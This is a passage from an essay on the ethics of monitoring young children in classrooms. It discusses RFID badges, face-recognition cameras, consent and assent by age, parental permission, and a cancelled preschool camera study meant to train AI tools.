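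There are decent reasons to make classroom sensors unobtrusive. Small children pull at equipment they can see, and a blinking gadget will distract them from their work. An unobtrusive sensor is not covert if the adults keep explaining it, which they have to do because nothing else in the room will remind anyone that it is there.

### The badges at Brittan Elementary

Even a badge worn round a child's neck can collect data covertly. On 18 January 2005, Brittan Elementary School in Sutter, a small town in California, introduced compulsory identity badges containing radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips. Its school district was apparently the first in the United States to do so, according to Associated Press' *California school tracking students*. SecurityInfoWatch reported that seventh- and eighth-graders had to wear the badges. These pupils were roughly 12 to 14, well above the age of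 the example class. InCom, a local start-up whose owners had ties to the school district, supplied the badges free.

The passive chips had no battery and transmitted only when a reader's radio signal reached them. RFID Journal's *RFID Takes Attendance—and Heat* (2005) describes how readers in the classroom doorways took attendance as pupils walked through. The front of the badge showed the pupil's name, photograph, grade and school, and a four-digit number.

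The school asked parents in its newsletter to make sure their children wore the badges at all times. The newsletter didn't mention the chips, according to Stanford CIS's *RFID Tags in Schools* (2005). That account is not fully reliable, because it says the scheme started in June, months after the scheme had ended. But RFID Journal's *Uproar Over School’s RFID Student Tracking* (2005), published during the dispute, also reported that the school had not adequately told parents that the system would track and record location.

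One couple made a formal complaint on 30 January. In a statement quoted in ACLU's *Parents and Civil Liberties Groups Urge Northern California School District*, they objected to the tracking of their child "without our consent or knowledge". Three civil liberties groups then wrote to the district. On 15 February, four weeks after the badges were introduced, InCom announced at a packed district meeting that it would end the pilot, as EPIC, one of the three groups, reported in *Victory for Students, Parents and Civil Liberties Groups* (2005).

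It is unclear whether anyone at the school meant to hide the chips. Either way, the newsletter was arguably worse than saying nothing, because it led parents to enforce a tracking scheme they did not know about.

### Face recognition in Serbian tender documents

Serbian parents could presumably see the cameras at their children's schools, but only the purchasing documents showed what the cameras could do. *How journalists can uncover invasive technology in public procurement portals* (Tesic, 2025) is a first-hand account of how reporters at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) collected the technical documents behind public tenders and searched them for face recognition under its various names. They found that more than 30 institutions, including schools and kindergartens, had bought the technology between 2015 and 2019, often under titles such as "video surveillance" or "security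 cameras".

The purchases continued, and BIRN found 13 contracts from 2022 and 2023 for equipment capable of face recognition. The buyers included primary and secondary schools in the town of Požega. A further search, which ran to the end of 2024, found more than 30 purchases. The journalists sent 32 requests for information, and ten institutions ignored them, according to the Serbian weekly Vreme. Serbian authorities also bought 196 cameras for 30 schools in Kosovo, some of which take pre-school children. There too, the tender documents apparently highlighted face recognition, according to Privacy International's *Serbia buys Dahua cameras for Kosovo schools*.

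Some institutions with cameras that can recognise faces said they never use the function, and none of these investigations found a school matching a child's face to a name. If the schools are telling the truth, parents did not know the cameras could recognise faces, but it is too early to call this covert collection of face data.

Nobody outside the schools has checked the cameras. Partneri Srbija asked Serbia's data protection commissioner to inspect the schools. In 2024 the commissioner's office sent them written questionnaires, accepted their answer that the cameras were "general" CCTV, and closed the matter without visiting or asking for the purchasing files. This account comes from Vink's *Unlawful Biometric Surveillance in Serbian Healthcare and Education Institutions* (2024), written for the fund that paid for the complaint, so it is the losing side's version. The office had been stricter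 in 2022, when it banned a health centre from processing biometric data and ordered it to delete the database. Partneri Srbija's *Digitalni nadzor u javnim ustanovama* (2026) points out that the law has not changed since.

### If nobody is ever hurt

If a school secretly recorded a classroom for a year and erased the recordings before anyone listened to them, no child would be treated any differently. Whether the school did anything wrong depends on what the objection to covert recording is. There are at least three objections, which people tend to treat as one.

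One objection to covert collection is that it is deceptive. Deceiving people means deliberately giving them a false belief or, on a broader view, deliberately leaving them with one. A head teacher who hides a microphone lets parents go on believing that the room is private. Most people think that a lie wrongs the person who hears it even if it does her no harm, because the liar has decided for her what she may know. So the objection does not depend on harm, except for strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. But it does not apply to a school that forgot to mention a microphone, because the omission was not deliberate. It is also doubtful that anyone can deceive a three-year-old about recording if she has no beliefs about it.

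The loss of the chance to object applies much more widely, because it doesn't depend on why the family didn't know. A mother might have asked the school not to record her son while he was struggling with a stammer. Once the school has recorded him without telling her, she has lost that chance, and deleting the recordings later doesn't restore it. Even where a school has the authority to record without anyone's agreement, as it does with the attendance register, parents who know can still argue, ask questions or complain to a regulator. In this respect covert collection is worse than a coercive consent form, since a family that signed under pressure at least knows what it signed. Small children, who might object to a monitoring vest by pulling it off, have no such way to refuse a microphone in the ceiling.

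Outside scrutiny is different, because it matters mainly as a protection against harm. Parents, reporters and regulators cannot correct a system they have never heard of. If the system did no harm, there was nothing to correct, and the objection fails as a complaint about this one school. However, somebody has to establish that no harm occurred. When the system is secret, only the school knows what happened, and it has a strong interest in saying that all was well. The Serbian commissioner accepted that sort of assurance. At Brittan, the parents found out and the scheme ended within weeks. Outsiders cannot tell harmless secret systems from harmful ones, which is a good reason to object to the practice even if many instances of it are harmless.

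### When the purpose changes later

A school can announce a recording properly and still end up with covert collection. Suppose parents agree to microphones for a study of vocabulary, and two years later the vendor runs the stored audio through software that rates anxiety. The parents know about the recording but not about the ratings, which are new information about their children that the vendor obtained without recording anything more. Although the school collected the audio openly, the family has lost the chance to object to the part it would probably have minded most, and the letter it received is now misleading.

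In *Children's Data Protection in Education Systems*, a report for a Council of Europe committee, Persson (2019) warns that the reuse of pupils' data can expand without schools or guardians knowing. Her examples come from administrative records, not classroom sensors. Bristol City Council in England was experimenting with nightly extracts of school pupil data to help predict which children might need social care. The city of Espoo, Finland, worked with Tieto, the company behind the Skellefteå attendance trial, to apply AI to health and social care data from 2002 to 2016, linked with early-years education data.

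Such predictions may help some children, but parents may be unaware of them even if nobody keeps them secret. Few parents who call to report a child's illness expect the absence to be used in a prediction about their family.

A dispute in England shows how little may happen when parents find out. Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* describes STEER Education, a company whose software tracks pupils' wellbeing. In 2019 parents complained that it could assess their children's mental health without consent. They also thought a ten-year record of a child's emotional development was excessive. STEER replied that it kept the data to give to the pupils at 16. The UK's data protection regulator found that STEER and its client schools had probably broken data protection law, and partly upheld concerns, including some about transparency and limits on what the data could be used for.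 It did not publicly report any enforcement action.

Data from room sensors can be reused in more ways than an attendance register. The register records only that a child was present, but an hour of video can be used to study questions that nobody had thought of when it was recorded. Deleting the video is the surest safeguard, since the vendor then can't find a new use for it. However, parents who dispute their child's rating as "isolated" can then no longer ask anyone to check it against the video.

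### General Comment No. 25

The most direct international guidance on this is the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*. General comments interpret the Convention on the Rights of the Child for the states that have joined it, but are not binding in the way the treaty is. The United States has never ratified the convention, so the guidance carries less weight in Texas or California than in Serbia.

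Under paragraph 75, any digital surveillance of children, along with the automated processing that goes with it, should not happen "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge". For "very young children", a parent or caregiver has to know. In commercial, educational and care settings there must also be a right to object, and whoever plans the surveillance should always consider the least intrusive means of serving the purpose.

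So the Committee accepts that a school may inform a very young child's parents instead of the child, but it doesn't say what age counts as "very young". An earlier general comment, from 2005, treats early childhood as the years below eight, and "very young" presumably means younger than that. A ten-year-old clearly has to be told, while for a three-year-old it is enough to tell her parents. The five-year-olds in the example class are somewhere in between, and a cautious school would tell them and their parents.

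Informing families isn't enough, though, because "routinely" and "indiscriminately" are separate conditions, and a system that rates every child all day seems to fail both. The paragraph doesn't define "surveillance", so a vendor could reply that a teaching aid doesn't count. That reply is convincing for a carbon dioxide sensor but not very convincing for a continuous record of who plays with whom.

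The right to object is also less clear than it appears. Paragraph 72 lets whoever controls the data override an objection by showing "legitimate, overriding grounds", but paragraph 75 mentions no such exception. Neither paragraph specifies what a school must do with a child whose family objects.

In paragraph 73, the Committee restricts the use of data to the purposes for which it was collected. If using the data in another setting could legitimately benefit the child, that use should be transparent, accountable and subject to the consent of the child or parent, as appropriate.

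Paragraph 103 goes further than paragraph 75 by listing, as an infringement of children's rights, the use of technology to document a child's activity and share it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent. It makes no exception for very young children. Read literally, it would mean that a nursery infringes a two-year-old's rights by sending her father photographs of her painting, which the Committee probably didn't intend. The rule makes good sense for a nine-year-old, though. A dashboard that shows her parents whom she played with at break is covert if she doesn't know about it, even if her parents do.

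### Would telling people spoil the data?

Researchers have a serious reason not to tell people about a recording. People who know about it may behave differently, an effect called reactivity. A teacher might speak more gently than usual, or an eight-year-old might perform for the microphone. Older pupils can react too. According to Privacy International, a contractor who reviewed American students' messages for a monitoring company saw them warn one another to watch what they said. A study that records only best behaviour intrudes on the children and reveals little about ordinary classrooms.

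The children most likely to spoil the data by acting differently once they know about a recorder also have the strongest claim to be told. Explaining the recorder to a three-year-old who can't grasp what it does will hardly change how she plays. A nine-year-old who would talk differently to her friends if she knew about it has a view about who should hear her. Keeping her ignorant so that she'll talk freely overrides that view to get the data.

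Researchers can also reduce reactivity without secrecy. They can let the children handle the badges, run the equipment for a couple of weeks, and throw away the early recordings. The novelty probably wears off for most children, but partly because they forget they are being recorded, so somebody has to remind them from time to time and accept a little reactivity in return. Researchers can also disclose the recording but withhold some details. Parents and teachers can agree to recording on unspecified days in a term, or to a study whose hypothesis they will hear at the end. They then know that something is being withheld and can refuse for that reason.

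Some distortion will remain, and it may make a few studies not worth doing. It matters less to a school that wants to help its pupils than to one that wants to study them. If children are kinder to a lonely classmate because they know about the badges, that does little harm, though the rating may miss the loneliness that returns when the badges come off. Secrecy is easier to defend when someone suspects that an adult is hurting a child and a warning would let the adult hide it. That is a reason to record one suspect secretly for a limited time, but not to record every child secretly all year.

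## What young children can understand, accept and refuse

If the school in the example tells its five-year-olds about the badges and they all nod, they haven't consented, even though they probably understand something about being watched.

Doctors and lawyers usually divide the capacity to consent into four parts. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) lists them as understanding the information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, reasoning about the decision, and expressing a choice. The list comes from medicine, but it applies reasonably well to decisions about classroom sensors.

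A child understands the isolation rating if she can explain in her own words that the badge sends her location to a computer, that the computer works out whom she plays with, and that her teacher sees the result. Appreciation is harder, because she would have to see that the computer might rate *her* as lonely, that the rating might be wrong, and that her teacher might treat her differently because of it. To reason about the badge, she would have to weigh a possible benefit, such as the teacher noticing that she has nobody to play with, against being tracked all day. To express a choice, she only has to show what she wants and more or less stick to it, which a three-year-old can do about wearing a vest.

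Young children find it hard to understand what can be inferred from monitoring data because they can't see an inference. An adult can show a child a camera and the picture it takes, but the idea that where she stood reveals whether she has friends is a bit strange even to adults. Future uses of the data are harder still. An adult can understand that the data may be used in ways no one has thought of yet, and refuse for that reason. To do the same, a young child would have to imagine being older and minding how the data was used.

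### The age at which children can consent

The most useful evidence comes from Dutch hospitals. *Key factors in children’s competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) covered 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for real clinical studies, mostly randomised trials. In a 15-to-20-minute interview, a clinician explained the study in simple language and tested the four abilities. Children counted as competent if at least two of three experts judged them so, and 100 of the 161 met this standard.

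Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent to consent, and those aged 9.6 and under generally were not. Age explained 56 percent of the variation in the experts' judgements, and intelligence another 13 percent. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot study of consent to genetic testing, found slightly higher limits of 11.8 and 10.0. If similar ages apply to classroom sensors, hardly any children between 3 and 11 can consent to them, except some of the oldest.

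The cut-offs may not apply to monitoring young children, since neither study tested consent to sensors and the Dutch sample included nobody under six. Hein and colleagues also acknowledge that the cut-offs depend on a moral judgement about how much understanding is enough. A badge sounds simpler than a trial with a placebo, but that may not help a five-year-old much. In the Dutch sample, 31 of the 36 children who faced a simple study were competent, against 69 of the 125 who faced a complex one, but complexity no longer made a significant difference once the researchers allowed for the children's own characteristics, chiefly age and intelligence.

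Some researchers think age is the wrong thing to look at. *Assent or Consent?* (2021), which draws on a long ethnographic study in a school in the north of England, argues that the ability to consent also depends on children's experience and confidence, the type of research, and how well the researcher talks to them. Children can also learn some of this ability. *Rereading assent in critical literacy research with young children* describes lessons in which children discussed assent as they would a text, and reports that they came to understand voluntary participation, confidentiality and risk. So if a school explains the badges only once, in assembly, its pupils will show less capacity to consent than they could have. But giving all 20 children in the example class an interview like the Dutch one would take five to seven hours in total.

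Asking the parents is quicker but not very reliable. In the Dutch study, experts judged 61 children incompetent to make the decision, but parents believed that 33 of them could make it. A parent who says a child understands the monitoring badge may be right, but someone should also ask the child.

### What children make of being watched

Young children are relaxed about tracking. Susan Gelman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues asked 329 children (aged 4 to 10) and adults whether it was acceptable to track someone's possessions with a GPS device. According to the abstract of this 2018 study, reprinted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2019), both groups found tracking more acceptable when the owner did it, but adults disapproved of tracking another person's things while young children approved. Roberts reports in *How do kids understand digital privacy?* that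 the team also asked children about being tracked themselves, and that those under six felt positive about it.

In the University of Michigan's *Young children unconcerned about digital tracking by strangers*, Gelman said that the findings raised serious concerns for children's safety. A vendor might instead conclude that five-year-olds don't mind badges, but Gelman's reading is better. A four-year-old who has lost a toy has good reason to like a device that finds things, but she has not accepted drawbacks she doesn't know about.

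Young children care about some kinds of privacy, and Persson calls it a myth that they don't. *An integrative review on children's perceived and experienced subjective digital well-being* cites a study by Sarkadi and colleagues in which children aged four to six said it was unacceptable to photograph them without permission. Gelman, Cuneo and colleagues (2021), in *The Roles of Privacy and Trust in Children's Evaluations and Explanations*, surveyed 416 people, from five-year-olds to adults. Even the youngest children, who were fairly tolerant overall, judged sharing private pictures more negatively than sharing pictures of stop signs. Photographs are familiar to children, who see someone point a phone at them and then see the result. They have no similar experience with location records, so they may object to a photo but willingly wear a badge that reveals far more.

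Five-year-olds can also work out roughly what someone sees through a camera. In *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention*, Onishi and Kanakogi (2026) gave five-year-olds in Osaka, Japan, a maths test while an adult supervised, either in the room or by video call. An instructor first told the video group that the supervisor could see them through the tablet's camera. Of the 37 children in that group, 34 knew that she could not see the side table where the answer sheet lay. Thirteen of them copied from it, compared with three of the 37 children whose supervisor was in the room. But only eight of the video group realised that she could not see the middle of the table they were sitting at. The researchers also secretly filmed all the children, and left three who had found the hidden camera out of the analysis.

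That experiment concerned a person watching live, not stored recordings or software that draws conclusions. There is little other evidence, so we can mostly only guess what five-year-olds would think of a computer that rates them as lonely. *Children’s privacy, autonomy, and digital identity in sharenting research*, a 2026 review of research on parents who post about their children online, found that only 7.8 percent of the studies it analysed in detail drew directly on children or adolescents, nearly all of them adolescents or older pre-teens.

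### Asking a child of 4, 7 or 10

Assent is a child's own agreement, in words or behaviour, when she cannot give legally valid consent. Dissent is her refusal, in words or behaviour. Hein and colleagues define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely puts up with a badge has not assented to it. Adults can easily miss the difference if they use the same procedures with children as with one another. In *Beyond yes or no*, Mills et al. (2026) warn that adult assumptions still shape much research with children.

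When asking a four-year-old to wear a location badge, a teacher has to stick to what is happening now. The child can walk around with the badge and watch her dot move on a laptop before the teacher asks whether she wants to wear it this morning. The teacher should ask only if the child is free to refuse, and there should be a tray for unwanted badges. A yes means only that the child is willing to wear the badge for now. EECERA's *Navigating the Ethical Paradox*, a researcher's post for a European early-childhood research association, observes that very young children readily join in playful data gathering without fully recognising the research behind it. If a school turned the badges into a superhero game, many children would say yes, but their agreement would mean very little.

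Many four-year-olds who want to stop being monitored will not say so. They take the badge off, hide it in the play kitchen, go stiff when someone fastens it, or stop visiting the reading corner after a recorder appears there. These behaviors can have other causes, such as an itchy badge or boredom with the reading corner. A teacher who suspects that the recorder is keeping a child away can move it and see whether the child comes back.

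Refusals may be fairly common. Machell, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Using Wearable Video Cameras to Assess Screen Use Contexts in Preschool-Aged Children*, asked children aged two to five in Melbourne to wear a small video camera at home. Eleven parents agreed, but two of the children refused. The other nine recorded an average of 5.4 hours of video, less than the 8 to 10 hours the researchers had hoped for from each child. One three-year-old recorded only about 20 minutes, perhaps because of a technical problem or because the child had had enough. At the same rate of refusal, three or four of the 20 children in the example class would refuse their badges. Fewer refusals would not prove that the class was happier to wear them, because children probably find it easier to refuse a parent at home than a teacher when everybody else is wearing a badge.

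A seven-year-old can probably understand that the information goes somewhere. The teacher might explain that the computer guesses who plays together, that it sometimes guesses wrong, and that she and the child's parents will see the guesses. She can then ask the child to explain it back. Kustatscher (2014), in *Informed Consent in School-Based Ethnography*, asked children aged five to seven to show whether they were taking part in her research by moving magnets with their photos on a surface in the classroom. A board like that would let a child give up her badge without arguing with an adult. It would also show the whole class who had opted out, so some children would probably copy their friends.

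By ten, some children are close to being able to consent. They should get much the same information as their parents, in plainer words, including how long the school keeps the data and what else it might use the data for. They also need time to think and a chance to give their answer privately to someone other than their teacher. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Children and clinical research* (2015) recommends seeking consent rather than assent from children who can understand the information and choose for themselves, usually along with their parents. Hein and colleagues suggest assessing children between 10 and 12 case by case.

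Schools sometimes ask only the parents, even when the pupils are old enough to decide. The UK's data protection regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School, which had introduced facial recognition and let parents opt their children out (ICO, 2024). The regulator found that most of the pupils were competent to consent for themselves, and that relying on the parental opt-out had prevented them from exercising their rights for about eight months.

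### "Children cannot consent, so adults may decide"

If five-year-olds cannot consent to badges, it doesn't follow that adults may simply decide for them, even though adults have to make decisions for small children all the time. An adult who consents to a recording gives up her claim not to be recorded. If a child cannot give up that claim, the natural conclusion is that she still has it.

Somebody has to act on a young child's behalf, in the way a trustee does. A guardian who manages a child's inheritance may invest it for her but may not spend it on himself, and the rules are strict because she cannot check what he does. On this view, a child's incapacity gives adults more duties towards her.

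A five-year-old who can't understand what she is agreeing to can't understand what she is refusing either, so her "no" is not a considered decision about data. Hein and colleagues treat the competence to refuse as part of the competence to consent. A trustee might therefore ignore what she says she wants. However, she would need to understand the risks if she were authorising them by agreeing, and refusing doesn't authorise any. Her refusal mostly shows that she dislikes something about the badge, and she knows more about that than anyone else in the room. Overruling her also has a drawback, since someone has to make a protesting child wear the badge.

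Adults sometimes have good reason to overrule a young child's refusal. They brush a four-year-old's teeth even when she objects, because brushing does her a good deal of good and can't be done without her. They have no such reason when a study offers a child no benefit. *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* (2019) considers such studies in the case of children who can form an opinion about taking part but cannot decide autonomously. It defends David Wendler and Seema Shah's claim that adults should not offer these children a choice about taking part. Its subtitle suggests that adults can instead get the child to affirm that she doesn't object.

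This distinction changes what an adult would say. An adult who asks a five-year-old "Would you like to be in our study?" is asking her to decide something she can't understand. If the adult asks "Is it all right if I put this on you?", she only has to say whether she minds. The second question also spares her a responsibility that, as Hein and colleagues argue, children should not carry before they are competent. However, a busy adult may take her silence for a yes.

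### The badge that keeps coming off

Suppose a boy's parents have agreed to the badges, but on four mornings in a row he has taken his off and buried it in the sandpit.

The teacher should first find out what bothers him. If he wears the badge happily once she clips it to his pocket, he was probably objecting to the vest. If he takes it off again, she should stop trying to get him to wear it. It helps to decide in advance how many times to try, because a five-year-old will nearly always give in to an adult who can keep asking. Giving him stickers for wearing it is not much better than asking repeatedly.

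If his parents agreed because they worry that he has no friends, the teacher can watch him at playtime for a week instead. Their agreement allows the school to offer him a badge, but it doesn't oblige him to wear one. Nobody has shown that an isolation rating, unlike a reliable seizure alarm, would do him enough good to justify making him wear the badge.

Even if a child takes his badge off only because his best friend did, the school loses little by allowing it. In a class of 20, the software loses data on 19 of the 190 pairs of children.

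If a boy refuses monitoring by burying his badge, the badge keeps transmitting, so the software registers that he has spent all morning in one spot and may well rate him as isolated. Switching the badge off doesn't help if the software treats missing data as zero contact. Even if the school removes him from the calculation, his friends' scores fall, because each child's score is the total of her talk with classmates, and talk with him is no longer counted. A girl who plays only with him would drop to zero. To respect his refusal, the school would therefore have to mark his friends' scores as unreliable too, or stop rating individual children.

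### A pupil's objection in the Protection of Freedoms Act

The law in England and Wales already lets a child's refusal override her parents' agreement, but only for the use of biometric information, such as fingerprints. Under section 26 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, a school that wants to use this information must notify each parent and get consent from at least one, and it may not go ahead if any parent objects. If the child refuses or objects at any time, the school must not process the information, "irrespective of any consent given by a parent", and must give her a reasonable alternative. According to the Act's explanatory notes, these rules came from a government promise to outlaw fingerprinting at school without parental permission, at a time when some schools were using fingerprints for library books and lunches.

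The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026) notes that the rule has no minimum age and that a child's objection, unlike a parent's, does not have to be in writing. The Welsh Government's *Protection of biometric information in schools and colleges* applies the rule to a learner "of any age".

Refusal works rather well for a five-year-old at a fingerprint reader. If she pulls her hand away, the school has to find another way to give her lunch, and nobody needs to ask whether she understands biometrics. English guidance says the alternative should not disadvantage her or burden her parents.

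A child's right to refuse works less well if she doesn't know she has it. The Department for Education tells schools to explain it in a way that suits the pupil's age. A children's guide from the Welsh Government includes a true-or-false quiz that asks whether readers already knew about the Data Protection Act 1998, which is of little use to a five-year-old. The child also relies on an adult to recognise that she is refusing and not just wriggling, and that adult may be busy with a long lunch queue. The Digital Futures Commission relays a complaint from the campaign group defenddigitalme that some UK schools make biometrics compulsory despite the law.

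The Act also covers only information recorded to recognise people. The Department for Education treats biometric data not used to identify a particular person as ordinary personal data. In the example class, if the ceiling camera recognised the boy's face to attach an engagement score to his name, he could stop it by refusing. If the software matched him by his badge number instead, he could not use this rule to stop it. That distinction makes sense in a law about fingerprints, but it shouldn't matter to the boy, because his teacher could receive the same score either way.

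If the camera does recognise faces, one five-year-old's refusal might mean the school has to switch off face recognition for the whole class. The software cannot skip his face without first comparing it with the faces it has stored, and that comparison is arguably processing that the Act forbids. The Department for Education reaches much the same result more directly by advising that live facial recognition, which scans everyone within range, is not appropriate in schools.

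Parliament could extend the right to cover inferences about a child's engagement or isolation. This would be simple for badges, which a child can leave in the tray. But if a camera or microphone covers the whole room, any child could veto a system that 19 other families might want. A school could avoid some of these conflicts by switching the equipment off for part of each day and keeping a well-stocked part of the room unmonitored, so that a child who minds being monitored has somewhere good to play.

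## Parental permission and its limits

However well a school treats the children who refuse monitoring, someone must still authorise it for those who don't mind. A five-year-old can't give that permission, so schools ask her parents. The reasons that entitle parents to decide for her also limit what they can agree to.

### Why parents may decide

If one adult told another what to eat, where to go and whom to see, we would call it oppression. The philosophical essay *Special Agents* argues that if children are persons too, parents' authority over them needs a justification.

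The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes two main kinds of justification for parents' rights. Jeffrey Blustein argues in his "priority thesis" that parents' duties to their child come first, and that parents acquire rights because they need them to carry out those duties. A father may choose his daughter's doctor, for example, because someone has to and he is responsible for her health. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift base parents' rights on the parents' own interest in raising a child and having her trust and affection, which they think deserves protection because adults can't get this good in any other way. They think parents have a right to read their children bedtime stories but not to send them to private schools, though both give some children an advantage over others.

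These theories differ in many ways but largely agree about classroom sensors. On Blustein's view, a mother may permit a badge if doing so is a reasonable way to look after her son, so permission given in return for a gift voucher would count for little. On the other view, she has rights of her own, but letting a company record her son's nursery does little for the closeness between them. She has no say over other people's children under either theory.

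The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions about her. It seems reasonable to let parents accept a small burden on a child for a decent purpose, but not a serious risk. A stricter standard, under which parents had to do whatever was best for their child, would stop them from permitting any study that helped only future children. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes, and often nobody knows what is best. Parents take toddlers along to an older sister's swimming lesson, for example, even though it does the toddler no good. Under the more lenient standard, parents could probably permit a recording that researchers delete after a month, but not a permanent file on their child's friendships.

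Parents' authority also shrinks as a child grows. Article 12 of the convention gives her views weight according to her age and maturity. Archard (2020), in *Hearing the child's voice*, observes that it isn't clear what giving weight to a child's views involves, since an adult makes her own choice and nobody has to weigh it. A workable rule for badges is to stop the monitoring if the child objects, and to require her parents' permission even if she agrees.

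### The right to an open future

Some decisions about a child still affect her as an adult. In response to a US Supreme Court case that let Amish families take their children out of school early, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". He thought children hold some rights "in trust", which they can't exercise yet but adults can violate in advance. His example was a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement, which somebody would violate by cutting off the baby's legs.

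The argument seems to fit monitoring data well. A woman of 25 can normally decide who learns that she was a lonely child. If a vendor still has her isolation ratings, her parents made part of that decision when she was five. Policy Horizons Canada's *Data collected about children could reshape their lives* (2025), a government forecasting paper, makes the related point that healthy development involves making mistakes without severe and lasting consequences.

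Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg never established this right. In Millum's view, Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading, because doing so violates a right the baby already has. Feinberg's more general argument also has a gap. It will be wrong to make certain choices for a child once she is autonomous, but it doesn't follow that making them now is wrong, because respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide, and she hasn't decided anything yet.

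Millum also asks how open the future has to be. If parents must preserve every option, the right is absurdly demanding, since a child who trains seriously as a violinist gives up other careers. If they need only preserve a reasonable range, Feinberg doesn't explain how to decide what is reasonable, and other moral considerations end up determining which options parents must preserve.

Millum seems to be right that the slogan doesn't settle how long a school should keep a video, but the objection to a permanent file doesn't depend on the slogan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists privacy among the welfare rights, which on the usual view children already have. A five-year-old can't waive her right to privacy, so her parents do that for her. They should need a much better reason to waive it permanently than to waive it until July, because she can't undo a permanent waiver when she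 is old enough to have an opinion.

### What silence means

Suppose that 12 of the 20 families in the example class say yes to the badges, three say no, and five never answer. Under opt-in, where the school records only children whose families have agreed, 12 children wear badges. Under opt-out, where the school records every child whose family hasn't refused, 17 do, even though the families' opinions are the same.

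The five silent families may have nothing in common. One form is still at the bottom of a school bag. One father can't read it. One mother dislikes the whole idea but doesn't want to annoy the teacher. Silence can sometimes express agreement, as when a chairman asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks, but everyone in that room has heard the question and knows how the chairman will take their silence. A school that sends home a letter on Thursday and starts recording on Monday has no idea whether this is true of its families. (Even a signed yes may not be enough, as in Skellefteå, where guardians had given explicit approval.)

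An opt-in policy requires the school to pursue parents for replies, whereas an opt-out policy requires parents to act if they want to stop monitoring they didn't ask for. A parent who works nights and reads English slowly needs longer to find, understand and return the form, and so may miss the deadline. An opt-out policy will therefore tend to include the children of parents with the least time and the least English, even if those parents object to the monitoring.

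Under opt-in, children whose parents don't reply will be missing from the data, so tools that developers build from it may work less well for them. This is probably the best argument for opt-out in research. However, researchers can also get more replies by translating the form, telephoning, or meeting parents at the school gate. That costs money, but it seems fairer for the people who want the data to pay for this than to collect data on children whose parents didn't answer.

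Some people think parents shouldn't have to make these decisions. PIPC, an American children's privacy organisation, warns that if schools couldn't consent on parents' behalf, parents would have to evaluate complicated risks themselves. It also cites a school superintendents' association, which fears that teachers would give up on useful software. Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, also think that permission overburdens parents, especially mothers, but they want the law to make companies responsible. Siibak et al. (2021), in *Children's data and privacy*, go further and ask internet companies to look for business models that collect no data from children.

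Unlike permission forms, limits on companies protect a child even if the parents never read anything. But no general rule can account for what only a family knows, such as that a girl and her mother have moved to get away from a violent relative, so the school still has to ask parents.

### The University of Washington's preschool cameras

In May 2026 the University of Washington ended a planned study of preschool classrooms after parents objected. 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* quotes the document sent to parents, which said that lead teachers might wear a small camera that filmed roughly what they saw and that researchers might also put a fixed camera in the room. They would record during the morning programme for up to 150 minutes per visit, on up to four visits in one month, for a total of up to ten hours.

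Gail Joseph and the university's Cultivate Learning team wanted to build AI tools that assess how well teachers and children interact. Trained staff would score the videos by hand to train the models, and each teacher would get a written summary. A related project, Cultivate Learning's *SABOL Vision Lab*, aims to coach early-years teachers in real time through wearable technology, because few have access to any coaching. This is a sensible aim. The study was largely about the teachers, but the researchers also planned to examine how individual children experienced the classroom, including how often each interacted with a teacher.

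The permission form listed uses for the videos but stated that uses were "not limited to" these. Short clips might appear in publications, conference talks and demonstration videos, or in a restricted dataset for other researchers. The team would blur faces and cut out names "whenever possible". It might process the videos with unnamed cloud-based AI services, under contracts that barred those companies from training their own models on them. Once the researchers had removed identifying details, they could use the information in future studies without asking the parents again.

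Parents could withdraw their child at any time without affecting her place, and the team would then remove any recordings that included her. However, the form warned that removal might not be possible once the researchers had used the recordings to train a model or grouped them with other data. Each training example slightly adjusts the numbers inside a model, and deleting the recording afterwards does not undo that adjustment. The surest way to remove one child's influence is to train the model again without the recordings that include her.

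The harm to any one child may be slight, because a model that scores teachers' questions is unlikely to reveal much about a particular four-year-old. But the right to withdraw would have weakened once training started, and parents had no way of knowing when that was. The researchers could easily have fixed this by giving parents a date before which no training would start.

One parent told the reporter that the idea of her child's likeness in "unknown AI tools" troubled her. She found the wording vague even as a native English speaker, and said that many families at the school were migrants who had received no form in their own languages. Cox (2026), in what seems to be the earlier version of the same article, also quotes Faith Boninger of the National Education Policy Center, who had seen only parts of the document. Boninger wanted to know who might receive the data, how long the researchers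 would keep it and who was funding the work. According to PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped*, she also objected to the words "not limited to", and rightly, since a parent can't weigh a use that nobody has described.

Accounts conflict on whether the study was opt-in or opt-out. Cox first wrote that the researchers had presented it as opt-out, and Privacy International's *Opt-out study involving bodyworn cameras in classrooms to train AI cancelled* repeats this. The current version of Cox's article attributes that understanding to one parent and adds the university's statement that a classroom could take part only with permission for every child.

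Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows* gives the university's position most fully. David Rey, a spokesperson, said that the team was using informed consent and following the rules of the university's ethics board, and that the classroom would have been excluded if any parent did not give permission. His colleague Jackson Holtz had said that families could opt out and that a single opt-out would exclude the class. If a family never replied, Rey's version would keep the cameras out of the classroom, but Holtz's might allow them.

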